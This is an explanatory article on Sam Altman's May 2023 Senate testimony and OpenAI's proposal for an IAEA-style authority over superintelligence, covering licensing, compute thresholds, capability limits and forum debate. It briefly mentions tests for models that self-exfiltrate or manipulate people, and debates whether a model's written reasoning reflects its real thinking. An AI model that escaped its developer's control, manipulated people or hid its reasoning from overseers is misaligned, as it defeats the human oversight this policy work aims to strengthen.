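# Altman's Senate testimony and OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence", May 2023

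## What did Sam Altman ask the Senate for on 16 May 2023?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the developers of the most capable AI systems should need a licence. The hearing dealt mostly with a domestic regulatory agency and present harms. On 22 May Altman and two fellow founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published "Governance of superintelligence", a short post proposing an international authority for AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have disagreed about how seriously to take the two statements, and much of the dispute concerns the differences between them.

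### OpenAI before the hearing

OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in 2015 with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. By 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company's for-profit arm and capped investors' earnings from it, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. Both are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables them to write, summarise and produce computer code. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, compared them to a smartphone's auto-complete function on a much larger and more complex scale.

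OpenAI had already written about regulation in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post of February 2023. It said it would act as if the risks of AGI were existential, meaning that they included human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It thought developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. "At some point", they might also need independent review before training a system, and the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. OpenAI also thought governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. Not everyone took this as a commitment. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, begins with an imaginary ExxonMobil that publishes an excellent statement on climate change and promises to do everything environmentalists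 want once the threat becomes real.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It quoted OpenAI's sentence about independent review and slower growth and replied, "We agree. That point is now." It also called for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first wave of names on 29 March, and by 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

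Much of the argument about OpenAI's intentions took place on LessWrong, a public forum whose members had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years before ChatGPT, and on the Alignment Forum, its smaller companion site for alignment research.

### The agency, the tests and the audits

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing of the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman testified alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticised the reliability of systems like OpenAI's, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight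 of A.I.* (2024), is safer to quote than the rush transcript that circulated on the day. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) merges some of Altman's answers with Hawley's questions and attributes both to Hawley.

Altman gave his fullest answer to Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume, among other things, that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, and then to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman named three:

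1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. A set of safety standards would rest on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. His example was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", in other words copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

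The agency would need the tests to have grounds for refusing a licence, and the audits to avoid depending on the developer for the test results.

Altman did not mention the agency in his opening statement or written testimony. Marcus brought it up first, telling Senator Richard Durbin that the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked Altman whether his tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He said he would be enthusiastic about an agency, and agreed with Graham that it should be able to put a company out of business. When Kennedy later asked for specifics, Altman listed the agency first.

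Kennedy also wanted the tests in writing. *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), Altman's reply of 22 June, described how OpenAI made such decisions for itself. He enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, the company's account of that model's risks and its countermeasures. A safety board gave extra review to models likely to have significantly greater abilities than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as a refusal rate for some category of risk, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. A regulator could hardly refuse a licence on this basis, because Altman did not specify what results a model would need to pass.

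### Which systems would need a licence?

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to "take a stab at" defining what a licensing law would cover. Altman said the easiest way would be a compute threshold, with any developer that used more than a set amount falling under the licensing regime. He said the threshold would have to change over time and might go down as researchers discover more efficient algorithms, since the same capability would then take less compute. He would prefer a capability threshold, which he thought harder to set but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

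A developer can calculate whether a training run will cross a compute threshold before it begins, but can be certain that a model crosses a capability threshold only once the model exists. Altman wanted licences for development as well as for release, so a capability threshold would require somebody to forecast what a model will be able to do, and he did not say who that would be.

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology. Altman first suggested labeling generated images, but agreed when she pointed out that this doesn't require a licensing scheme. Licensing, he said, was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. This is hard to reconcile with his first example to Ossoff, a threshold based on a model's ability to persuade. Read literally, that threshold might have covered some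 of the models of May 2023. Earlier that morning, Altman had told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year, and Marcus had cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Altman's example of biological agents fits his answer to Hirono better.

He was more consistent in wanting to leave out start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, and let them work under a lighter framework. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead, though he granted that a smaller model can still cause great harm.

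The wording of the request itself shifted between the documents and the hearing room.

| Occasion | What Altman asked for | For which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared testimony | "licensing or registration requirements", with incentives for full compliance | Models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities" |
| Opening statement, 16 May | "licensing and testing requirements" | Models "above a threshold of capabilities" |
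| Answer to Kennedy, 16 May | An agency that grants and revokes licences, with safety tests and audits | "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" |
| Written answers, 22 June | "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" | "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" |

(OpenAI's website gives 22 June as the date of the prepared testimony too, but the Senate lists it among the papers of the May hearing.)

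The small differences in wording have larger legal effects. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government what it is building, while a licence requires it to wait for permission, which can be taken away. The "or" in the prepared testimony therefore left Congress free to choose registration, the weaker rule. When he spoke, Altman replaced registration with testing but softened "should consider" to "might consider". He dropped the hedges altogether in his exchange with Kennedy.

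Altman's June answer included all three instruments together, but OpenAI now supported their "development", and only for future models. The answer left out the new agency and began instead with the laws that already apply to AI, international efforts to harmonise standards, and voluntary commitments by companies. Altman did defend licensing as common in high-risk fields such as air travel, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. He described how to define the models and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms as open questions. It seems fair to treat his statements as versions of one proposal, the strongest of which he gave to a senator who had demanded specifics.

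### Other countries, and the pause

Durbin pointed out to Marcus that an American agency has no power over a developer abroad. Marcus wanted an international agency for AI but said that the question of its authority was above his pay grade. Altman said that the United States should lead and act first, but that "to be effective, we do need something global". He cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to verify that nobody diverts material to weapons. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but thought it workable because advanced models need specialised chips and few competitive ones exist. The United States has power over the companies in the supply chain, he argued, so it could set standards that other countries would have to join. When Graham raised China, Altman softened his position slightly, saying that a world organisation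 was not necessary so long as some set of controls had global effect. "Governance of superintelligence", which he signed six days later, made a more definite proposal.

Altman was firmer in opposing a six-month pause. When Hawley asked whether the signers of the March letter were right to call for one, Marcus, who had signed it, said that he took it "spiritually, not literally" and cared more about holding back mass deployment until developers could make a good case for safety. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he thought the letter had the wrong frame, and asked what would happen after six months and whether everyone would then stop for another six. He wanted audits, red teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and safety standards, "not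 a calendar-clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and have to stop, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

In this answer, Altman spoke of standards that a model must pass "before training". To Kennedy, he had described tests before deployment, which is a later and much weaker checkpoint if the danger can arise during training itself. His statement about GPT-5 also did not commit him to anything. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* observed that having no plans to train a model in the next six months differs from planning not to train it, and that both differ from a strong commitment.

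### The worst fear

Early in the hearing, Blumenthal read Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

Altman answered about jobs, where he expected a significant impact that was hard to predict. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" that does tasks rather than whole jobs, and was optimistic about the work of the future. Montgomery spoke about training in new skills. Marcus gave his own view of employment, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," Marcus said, adding that it was relevant to find out.

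When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman returned briefly to jobs, then said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, and Blumenthal did not press him. Near the end of the hearing, Altman said it was appropriate that the day had focused mostly on current risks, but he asked for time on the challenges of more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away.

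The line that Blumenthal read out comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the first of two posts on Altman's personal blog. Altman wrote there that a superhuman machine need not be evil to kill everyone. More probably, it would not care about people and would wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, much as people wash their hands without ill will towards bacteria. The passage is not about jobs. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) suggests that he published the second post in the first week of March 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. Neither post was obscure by the time of the hearing, because a LessWrong user had reposted both a few weeks before, as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*.

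In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, which he thought would require a new agency. He proposed that regulators watch for groups training such a system, and that companies periodically show regulators their current capabilities without having to disclose their methods. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", the law could require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. He was not very optimistic that these requirements would stop anything except accidental errors. He also wanted public money for groups that complied, and a rule that the first such machine must do no harm to humanity, though he conceded that nobody knew how to implement that rule.

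Much of what Altman told the Senate therefore dated from 2015, including the agency, the monitoring, the outside review and a rough idea of a threshold. This counts against the suspicion that he thought of regulation only once he had a leading product to protect. The licence was new, however, and it is the part that can keep a competitor out. His view of the downsides of regulation had also changed. In 2015 he did not think a little regulation would overcome American companies' head start. In 2023, when Welch asked about the perils of an agency, the first peril he named was that it might slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" make faster progress.

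### Doubts about an agency

Montgomery argued against creating a new regulator. IBM wanted what she called precision regulation, in which the law governs particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, people would know when they were dealing with a machine, and companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that building a new agency might delay action on current harms. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so." She allowed that some systems might need a licence.

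Montgomery's position weakened under questioning. Senator Chris Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono's objection is more fundamental. The same model can be used for a joke or for election fraud, so it is not obvious which "use" the law should regulate. Montgomery answered "Oh, absolutely" when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency alongside the present ones.

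Hawley distrusted agencies on other grounds. He said they usually end up "captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he preferred to give people harmed by AI a federal right to sue. Altman thought people could already sue but welcomed clearer laws. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman, who told him in the same exchange that he held no equity in OpenAI, said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and, above all, scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and the bodies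 he listed included the IAEA, which Altman had cited to Durbin as the precedent.

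## What did OpenAI's post of 22 May propose, and how would it work?

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an authority over superintelligence modelled on the IAEA. Blumenthal had brought up the same agency six days earlier, while doubting that regulators could keep up with AI companies. The post defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". Its authors thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the time. Since the risk might be existential, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive". The post, which is under a thousand words long, offered three ideas as their "initial thinking".

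### Coordination and a yearly limit

The first idea was "some degree of coordination" among the leading developers, to keep the development of superintelligence safe and help society absorb it. OpenAI suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that "we could collectively agree", with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how much capability at the frontier grows each year. OpenAI also called for holding individual companies to "an extremely high standard" of responsibility, but did not describe the standard.

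The nuclear precedent for a joint government project is the Baruch Plan of the 1940s, not the IAEA. The plan would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of them discuss the plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. OpenAI did not name the governments it had in mind, but a merged AI project that grew out of American companies would invite the same suspicion. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a version that mostly postpones this problem. The United States, its allies and private companies would pool their largest training runs at secure sites, and agreements with adversaries would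 come last.

The yearly limit is the more unusual suggestion. To apply it, somebody would have to choose a measure of capability, set a permitted rate of increase and test every leading model. OpenAI proposed no measure, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since produced a plausible one. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, runs a model on the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

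Suppose governments adopt the time horizon and permit one doubling a year. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. At that pace, the horizon doubles three times a year, growing eightfold. Under the limit, the same growth would take three years. If the best model began with a horizon of 24 hours, its successors could reach at most 48 hours a year later, instead of 192.

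Whether this would restrain anything dangerous depends on how capability is measured. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update of the plot found fast gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer and weaker results on tasks that require judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A limit on the time horizon would therefore mainly restrict progress in programming and similar work. A developer could comply with it while its models improved quickly at persuasion, one of the capabilities that worried Altman at the hearing.

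The limit also has the same timing problem as a capability threshold, because a developer that exceeds it has already built the system. To avoid this, the developer would have to train in small steps and test between them. Because the limit applies "at the frontier", it would slow the leading developer while its rivals caught up. OpenAI did not say who would then take the next permitted step.

### The authority and its powers

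OpenAI's second idea was that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The authority would cover "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold", and it would be able to:

- inspect systems;
- require audits;
- test for compliance with safety standards;
- restrict the degree of deployment;
- impose requirements on levels of security.

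The list ends in "etc.", so OpenAI did not mean it to be complete, but it omits licences, which were Altman's main request to the Senate. The post mentions licences only later, among the "burdensome mechanisms" from which smaller projects should be free. The list also includes no express power to forbid a training run. An inspector might find a reason to stop one, but the only explicit restriction on development, as opposed to release, is the yearly limit.

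OpenAI wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Under its proposal, companies would first voluntarily begin to implement some of what the authority might one day require, then individual countries would implement it, and the international authority would come "eventually". The American agency that Altman had described to Kennedy would fit the second step. OpenAI gave no condition for moving from one step to the next, so a company could remain at the voluntary stage indefinitely without departing from the plan.

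The post has two sentences on its third idea, the technical capability to make a superintelligence safe. OpenAI called this "an open research question" on which it and others were working hard. The authority's work depends on the answer, because an inspector can test a system against a safety standard only if somebody knows how to tell whether a superintelligence is safe. OpenAI did not say what should happen if developers learned to build superintelligence before they learned to make it safe.

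### Exemptions, public input and the reasons for building

Companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation. OpenAI judged the risks of 2023's systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying similar standards to them would draw attention away from much more powerful systems.

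OpenAI wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. It thought people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and that each user should have wide control within those limits. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, but planned to experiment. It is not obvious how worldwide decisions about defaults fit with leaving each country to decide what an AI may say.

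The founders then gave two reasons for building the technology at all. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and saw early signs of this in education, creative work and personal productivity. They also thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop, because the benefits are large, the cost of building it falls each year, and the number of developers is growing. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Writers on the alignment forums disputed the second reason.

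### What the post added to the testimony

The Decoder reported that OpenAI was repeating a call it had made at the Senate hearing for an agency like the IAEA. This conflates two proposals. Altman had mentioned the IAEA to Durbin as a precedent, but he asked Congress for a national licensing agency. Quartz distinguished the licensing agency from the international authority for AI systems more intelligent than people.

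Besides setting out the authority's powers, the post refers to existential risk, a term Altman had not used with the senators, to whom he had spoken of "significant harm to the world". It also suggests limiting the growth of capability, which he had not proposed to them. Six days earlier, he had argued against a six-month pause. A limit differs from a pause because it lets development continue at a permitted rate, but a strict enough limit would slow the leading companies for far longer than six months.

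The post gives no figure for the threshold or the yearly limit, and no way to measure capability. It does not name a treaty or law that would give the authority its powers, set a penalty for companies or countries that refuse to cooperate, or give a date. The post was too short to contain a draft treaty, and OpenAI described its ideas as a starting point. Later proposals have been more specific. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a plan by Robinson for immediate talks between the United States and China to establish an initial international AI agency by 2028.

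### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's inspections are based on agreements with states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In exchange, the nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Each state without weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and gives it lists of all nuclear material and facilities in the country. The agency verifies that the lists are correct and complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 190 states were under safeguards in 2024.

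Much of the verification is accounting. As the IAEA describes it, inspectors audit a facility's records, compare them with the state's reports and check the material on site. They also install cameras and tamper-proof seals, and take environmental samples. On routine inspections, they may go only to certain "strategic points" in a facility, through which nuclear material should pass. If a state's information is inadequate, the agency may carry out a special inspection. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice, so they can also look for undeclared activities.

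Under the IAEA's founding Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. If the state does not comply, the agency can cut off its assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied and suspend the state's membership privileges. Harsher measures are up to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

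Iran's case shows how much depends on that last step. The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it did not. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3. This time China and Russia voted against, and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely. Iran had refused inspectors access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the inspectors could not force their way in. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) adds that the agency could not verify the status of Iran's near weapons-grade uranium, a stockpile it puts at 440.9 kilograms.

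Compared with this agency, OpenAI's authority would be much stronger:

| Power in OpenAI's post | Nearest power of the IAEA |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspects facilities, within the terms of a state's agreement |
| Require audits | Audits records of nuclear material |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Only for its own operations, for projects it assists, or at a state's request |
| Restrict deployment | No general power; approves the design of facilities only in projects it assists or on request |
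| Impose levels of security | No general power; physical protection is a national responsibility |

The IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It leaves decisions about whether reactors are safe enough to run to national regulators, such as the one Graham had mentioned at the hearing. The international authority OpenAI proposed would do the equivalent of both jobs for AI.

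Another gap, perhaps the most awkward, is that an authority for superintelligence would have to constrain the countries that are ahead, while the nuclear system was designed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. That system leaves the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states outside inspection. These states accept safeguards only by voluntary offer, and the safeguards cover civilian material and sites, as the Arms Control Association explains. Two of the five, the United States and China, are also home to leading AI developers.

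### Is compute like uranium?

OpenAI thought such an authority could work because "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way". AI chips would be monitored much as nuclear material is. Belfield makes the best case for this comparison. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The largest training runs are also hard to hide. If trends continue, Belfield expects that a run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. An inspectorate could then concentrate on five to ten companies.

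Belfield also argues that an agency could monitor the training of AI models much as inspectors monitor uranium enrichment. This answers the common objection that AI is intangible software. A finished model is intangible, but training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. The agency could, for example, send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield also proposes an incentive to comply, which OpenAI's post lacks. Countries that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips.

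Other work supports parts of this case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. For AI, an inspector would have to confirm both that declared chips are being used as their owner claims and that there are no large undeclared stocks elsewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the IAEA's record of detection, including Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after it was caught, so its case is better evidence that inspectors can detect violations than that they can prevent them.

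The main argument against the comparison with the IAEA is that AI capabilities have no equivalent to what nuclear inspectors can measure, such as the number of centrifuges, the ratio of isotopes in a sample and traces of fissile material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this argument and says that an "IAEA for AI" that ignored the difference would "transfer the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". Hatz's review adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that once somebody releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, others can run it without repeating the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the nuclear system took decades to build, still has significant gaps and depends on states' consent.

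These arguments are more compatible than they look. Belfield gives good reasons to think that an authority could find out where large training runs take place, which would help greatly with the inspections and audits in OpenAI's list. Compliance tests and limits on deployment are harder, because they require the authority to know what a model can do. Belfield reasonably answers that evaluations will supply evidence about particular risks. But methods for evaluating models are much less settled than methods for measuring isotopes, and METR's difficulties with judgment tasks suggest that this will not change soon.

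The comparison is also weak because the amount of compute needed for a given capability falls as developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The IAEA's director general has estimated that Iran's 440.9 kilograms could make as many as ten bombs, or about 44 kilograms each.

A second example shows the effect on a threshold. Suppose that an authority regulates every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, the level that Belfield uses, and that the compute needed for a given capability halves each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take half as many in a year, a quarter in two years and an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, in three. That is far below the fixed threshold, and less than the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4, so the rule would no longer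 cover the system even though it would be as dangerous as before.

The authority could lower the threshold at the same pace, as Altman had told Ossoff might be necessary. This would keep the most dangerous capabilities under supervision as they spread, but the authority would have to monitor runs only an eighth as large, and its inspectors would have more work every year. Over time it would also reach the smaller companies and open-source projects that OpenAI wanted to exempt. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it continues to catch only the few largest systems. That would keep the burden on the leading developers but let capabilities that were once the most dangerous spread without supervision. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms, or in ways of spreading a training run across many sites, would make the whole scheme "much less motivating". OpenAI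 argued against trying to stop superintelligence because the cost of building it falls each year, and the same trend would make any fixed compute threshold less effective.

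## How did alignment writers judge the testimony and the post?

Alignment writers argued mainly about whether Altman was being frank, and about why a company that feared superintelligence was trying to build it. They said little about how an inspectorate would work. Most of the discussion took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum rather than on the Alignment Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and AI has long been one of its main concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who cross-posts a weekly AI newsletter to LessWrong, covered the hearing in *AI #12* (2023) and the post in *AI #13* (2023), and collected other people's reactions in both.

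### Was Altman candid?

Commentators who worried about extinction noticed that Altman did not openly raise it at the hearing. Diziet (2023), a LessWrong user, wrote in *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight* that Altman had discussed such risks before but "was not explicit about them in the hearing". *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* notes in brackets that Altman did not correct Blumenthal's suggestion that he had meant jobs. Mowshowitz thought Altman had "clearly made a strategic decision not to bring up that everyone might die", while taking care to imply it to anyone paying attention. Arthur B., a Twitter user whose reaction Mowshowitz collected, was kinder to Blumenthal, saying it was not crazy to assume that Altman meant only job losses, given that he was rushing to build the technology himself.

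On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who admitted to engaging only briefly with the testimony called it mostly good, but said that Altman had focused on weak AI and at times avoided existential risk in a way that "felt dishonest". The commenter found the same fault in the post, which compared the output of future AI systems with that of a large corporation. The commenter called this a euphemism for something more like thousands of years of progress arriving quickly, and did not believe that the post's authors thought the comparison reasonable.

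Somebody who worked at OpenAI and had given feedback on the post replied that they did not love the corporation comparison either, but saw it as one of many ways to convey the stakes, which OpenAI described differently to different audiences. They argued that most people would find it pretty crazy that computers might soon be as capable as a large corporation, and that a company loudly comparing its product to nuclear weapons was hardly playing it down. Another commenter, with years in corporate research, defended the comparison as literally accurate, because once a program can do a researcher's job, a company can run a hundred copies of it around the clock.

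These replies defend the post well. It named existential risk outright, and the corporation appears in its forecast for the next ten years, whereas it defined superintelligence as something far beyond AGI. The replies defend the testimony less well. The need to suit an audience explains why a witness would not open by talking about extinction, but Blumenthal had already read Altman's sentence aloud and misunderstood it, so Altman only had to point out the misunderstanding.

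Marcus, who had pressed for Altman to name his worst fear, vouched for him later in the hearing. Hendrix records him telling the senators that Altman's sincerity about those fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him, in a way that television did not convey. Marcus's word carries some weight because he had also said that morning that OpenAI was "largely beholden to Microsoft". But Altman could have been sincerely afraid and still decided not to tell the Senate what he feared. Senators may also have heard more in private, since Diziet noticed several allusions to earlier conversations between the witnesses and members of Congress.

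Observers disagreed about what the three-hour hearing had focused on. Mowshowitz wrote that the opening statements showed that nobody involved cared about existential risk or was likely even aware of it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI #12* called this a significant overstatement, because Hawley had asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. In WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the journalist Will Oremus complained instead that the hearing dwelt on speculative harms at the expense of present misuse. The transcript mostly supports Diziet's view that near-term harms dominated. The senators asked at length about elections, copyright, privacy and local news, and only Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that AI might kill everybody.

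### Why keep building?

The longest argument was on LessWrong, under *[Linkpost] “Governance of superintelligence” by OpenAI*. One commenter found it "bonkers crazy" that OpenAI thought the best it could do was keep making AI as smart as possible, as fast as possible. The commenter also complained, sarcastically, that OpenAI hadn't explained why a halt would be "unintuitively risky".

Another commenter tried to explain the reasoning, drawing partly on Altman's earlier writing. The argument rests on compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that nobody yet uses for AI. If chips keep improving for another five years before anyone discovers that language models can lead to AGI, whoever discovers it can use all the spare power at once. They might then succeed at the first attempt, "with no public discussion and little alignment effort". Steady progress would use the power as it appears,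 leaving less for a sudden jump.

The commenter added that language models may be the easiest kind of AGI to align. A basic language model answers questions and has no goals of its own. People can give it instructions in ordinary language and read the steps of its reasoning. The commenter feared agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If companies slowed down on language models, such agents might overtake those models before anyone saw the danger. The commenter called OpenAI's logic "obviously self-serving, but actually pretty solid".

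The critic first attacked the overhang argument, saying that it assumes an imaginary rival who will eventually scale up without restraint, and that a developer then cites this rival to justify doing the same now. The critic also argued that OpenAI's success was making the problem worse. Chipmakers had begun to build hardware specially for giant models. Training such a model also requires somebody to work out suitable designs, methods, data and data centres. These requirements were barriers to entry, and a company worried about sudden jumps would have left them in place and published less. The critic compared published research results to fissile material left lying around.

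The defender conceded that everyone's odds would be better if all developers went much more slowly, but argued that a single developer that steps aside slows progress only slightly, and somebody else then uses the overhang. The defender considered regulation a separate matter because adequate regulation would slow everyone.

Spare computing power does make a sudden jump easier, as the overhang argument holds. The argument is weaker as a reason to race, because it assumes that the supply of chips doesn't depend on the AI companies, when their own demand is part of what drives it. It is also no reason to oppose a limit that binds every developer.

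However, it does expose a problem with the yearly limit in OpenAI's post. In the earlier example, the limit cuts yearly growth from eightfold to twofold. If chips and methods kept improving at the old pace, the attainable time horizon would be four times the permitted one after a year and 64 times after three. A developer that broke the rules in the third year could make the kind of leap the defender feared. The authority would therefore have to restrain the growth of computing power as well. The defender thought slowing and metering progress this way was possible, but even harder than alignment.

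The claim about language models fared worse. A third participant called the choice between language models and reinforcement-learning agents a false dichotomy, because people would build agents out of language models, as they were already doing in May 2023 with AutoGPT, a program that lets a model set itself tasks and carry them out. The participant argued that each improvement in the models would make such agents more capable and leave less time to align them, and that there was no need to hurry if reinforcement-learning agents were still far off. The defender answered that agents built from language models would still be much easier to align, because they take their goals and summarise their thoughts in plain language.

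For the critic, the main question was whether a model really does its thinking in the text it writes. The critic suspected that much of the thinking happens elsewhere, in something like an inner mind. The defender admitted that the written reasoning is unreliable. When researchers change an intermediate step, the final answer often stays the same, which suggests that it didn't depend on that step. As a precaution, the defender proposed starting the model afresh on each question, with only the relevant information, so that the system works like a committee and no single train of thought can build up. The defender added that this was not "remotely a solution".

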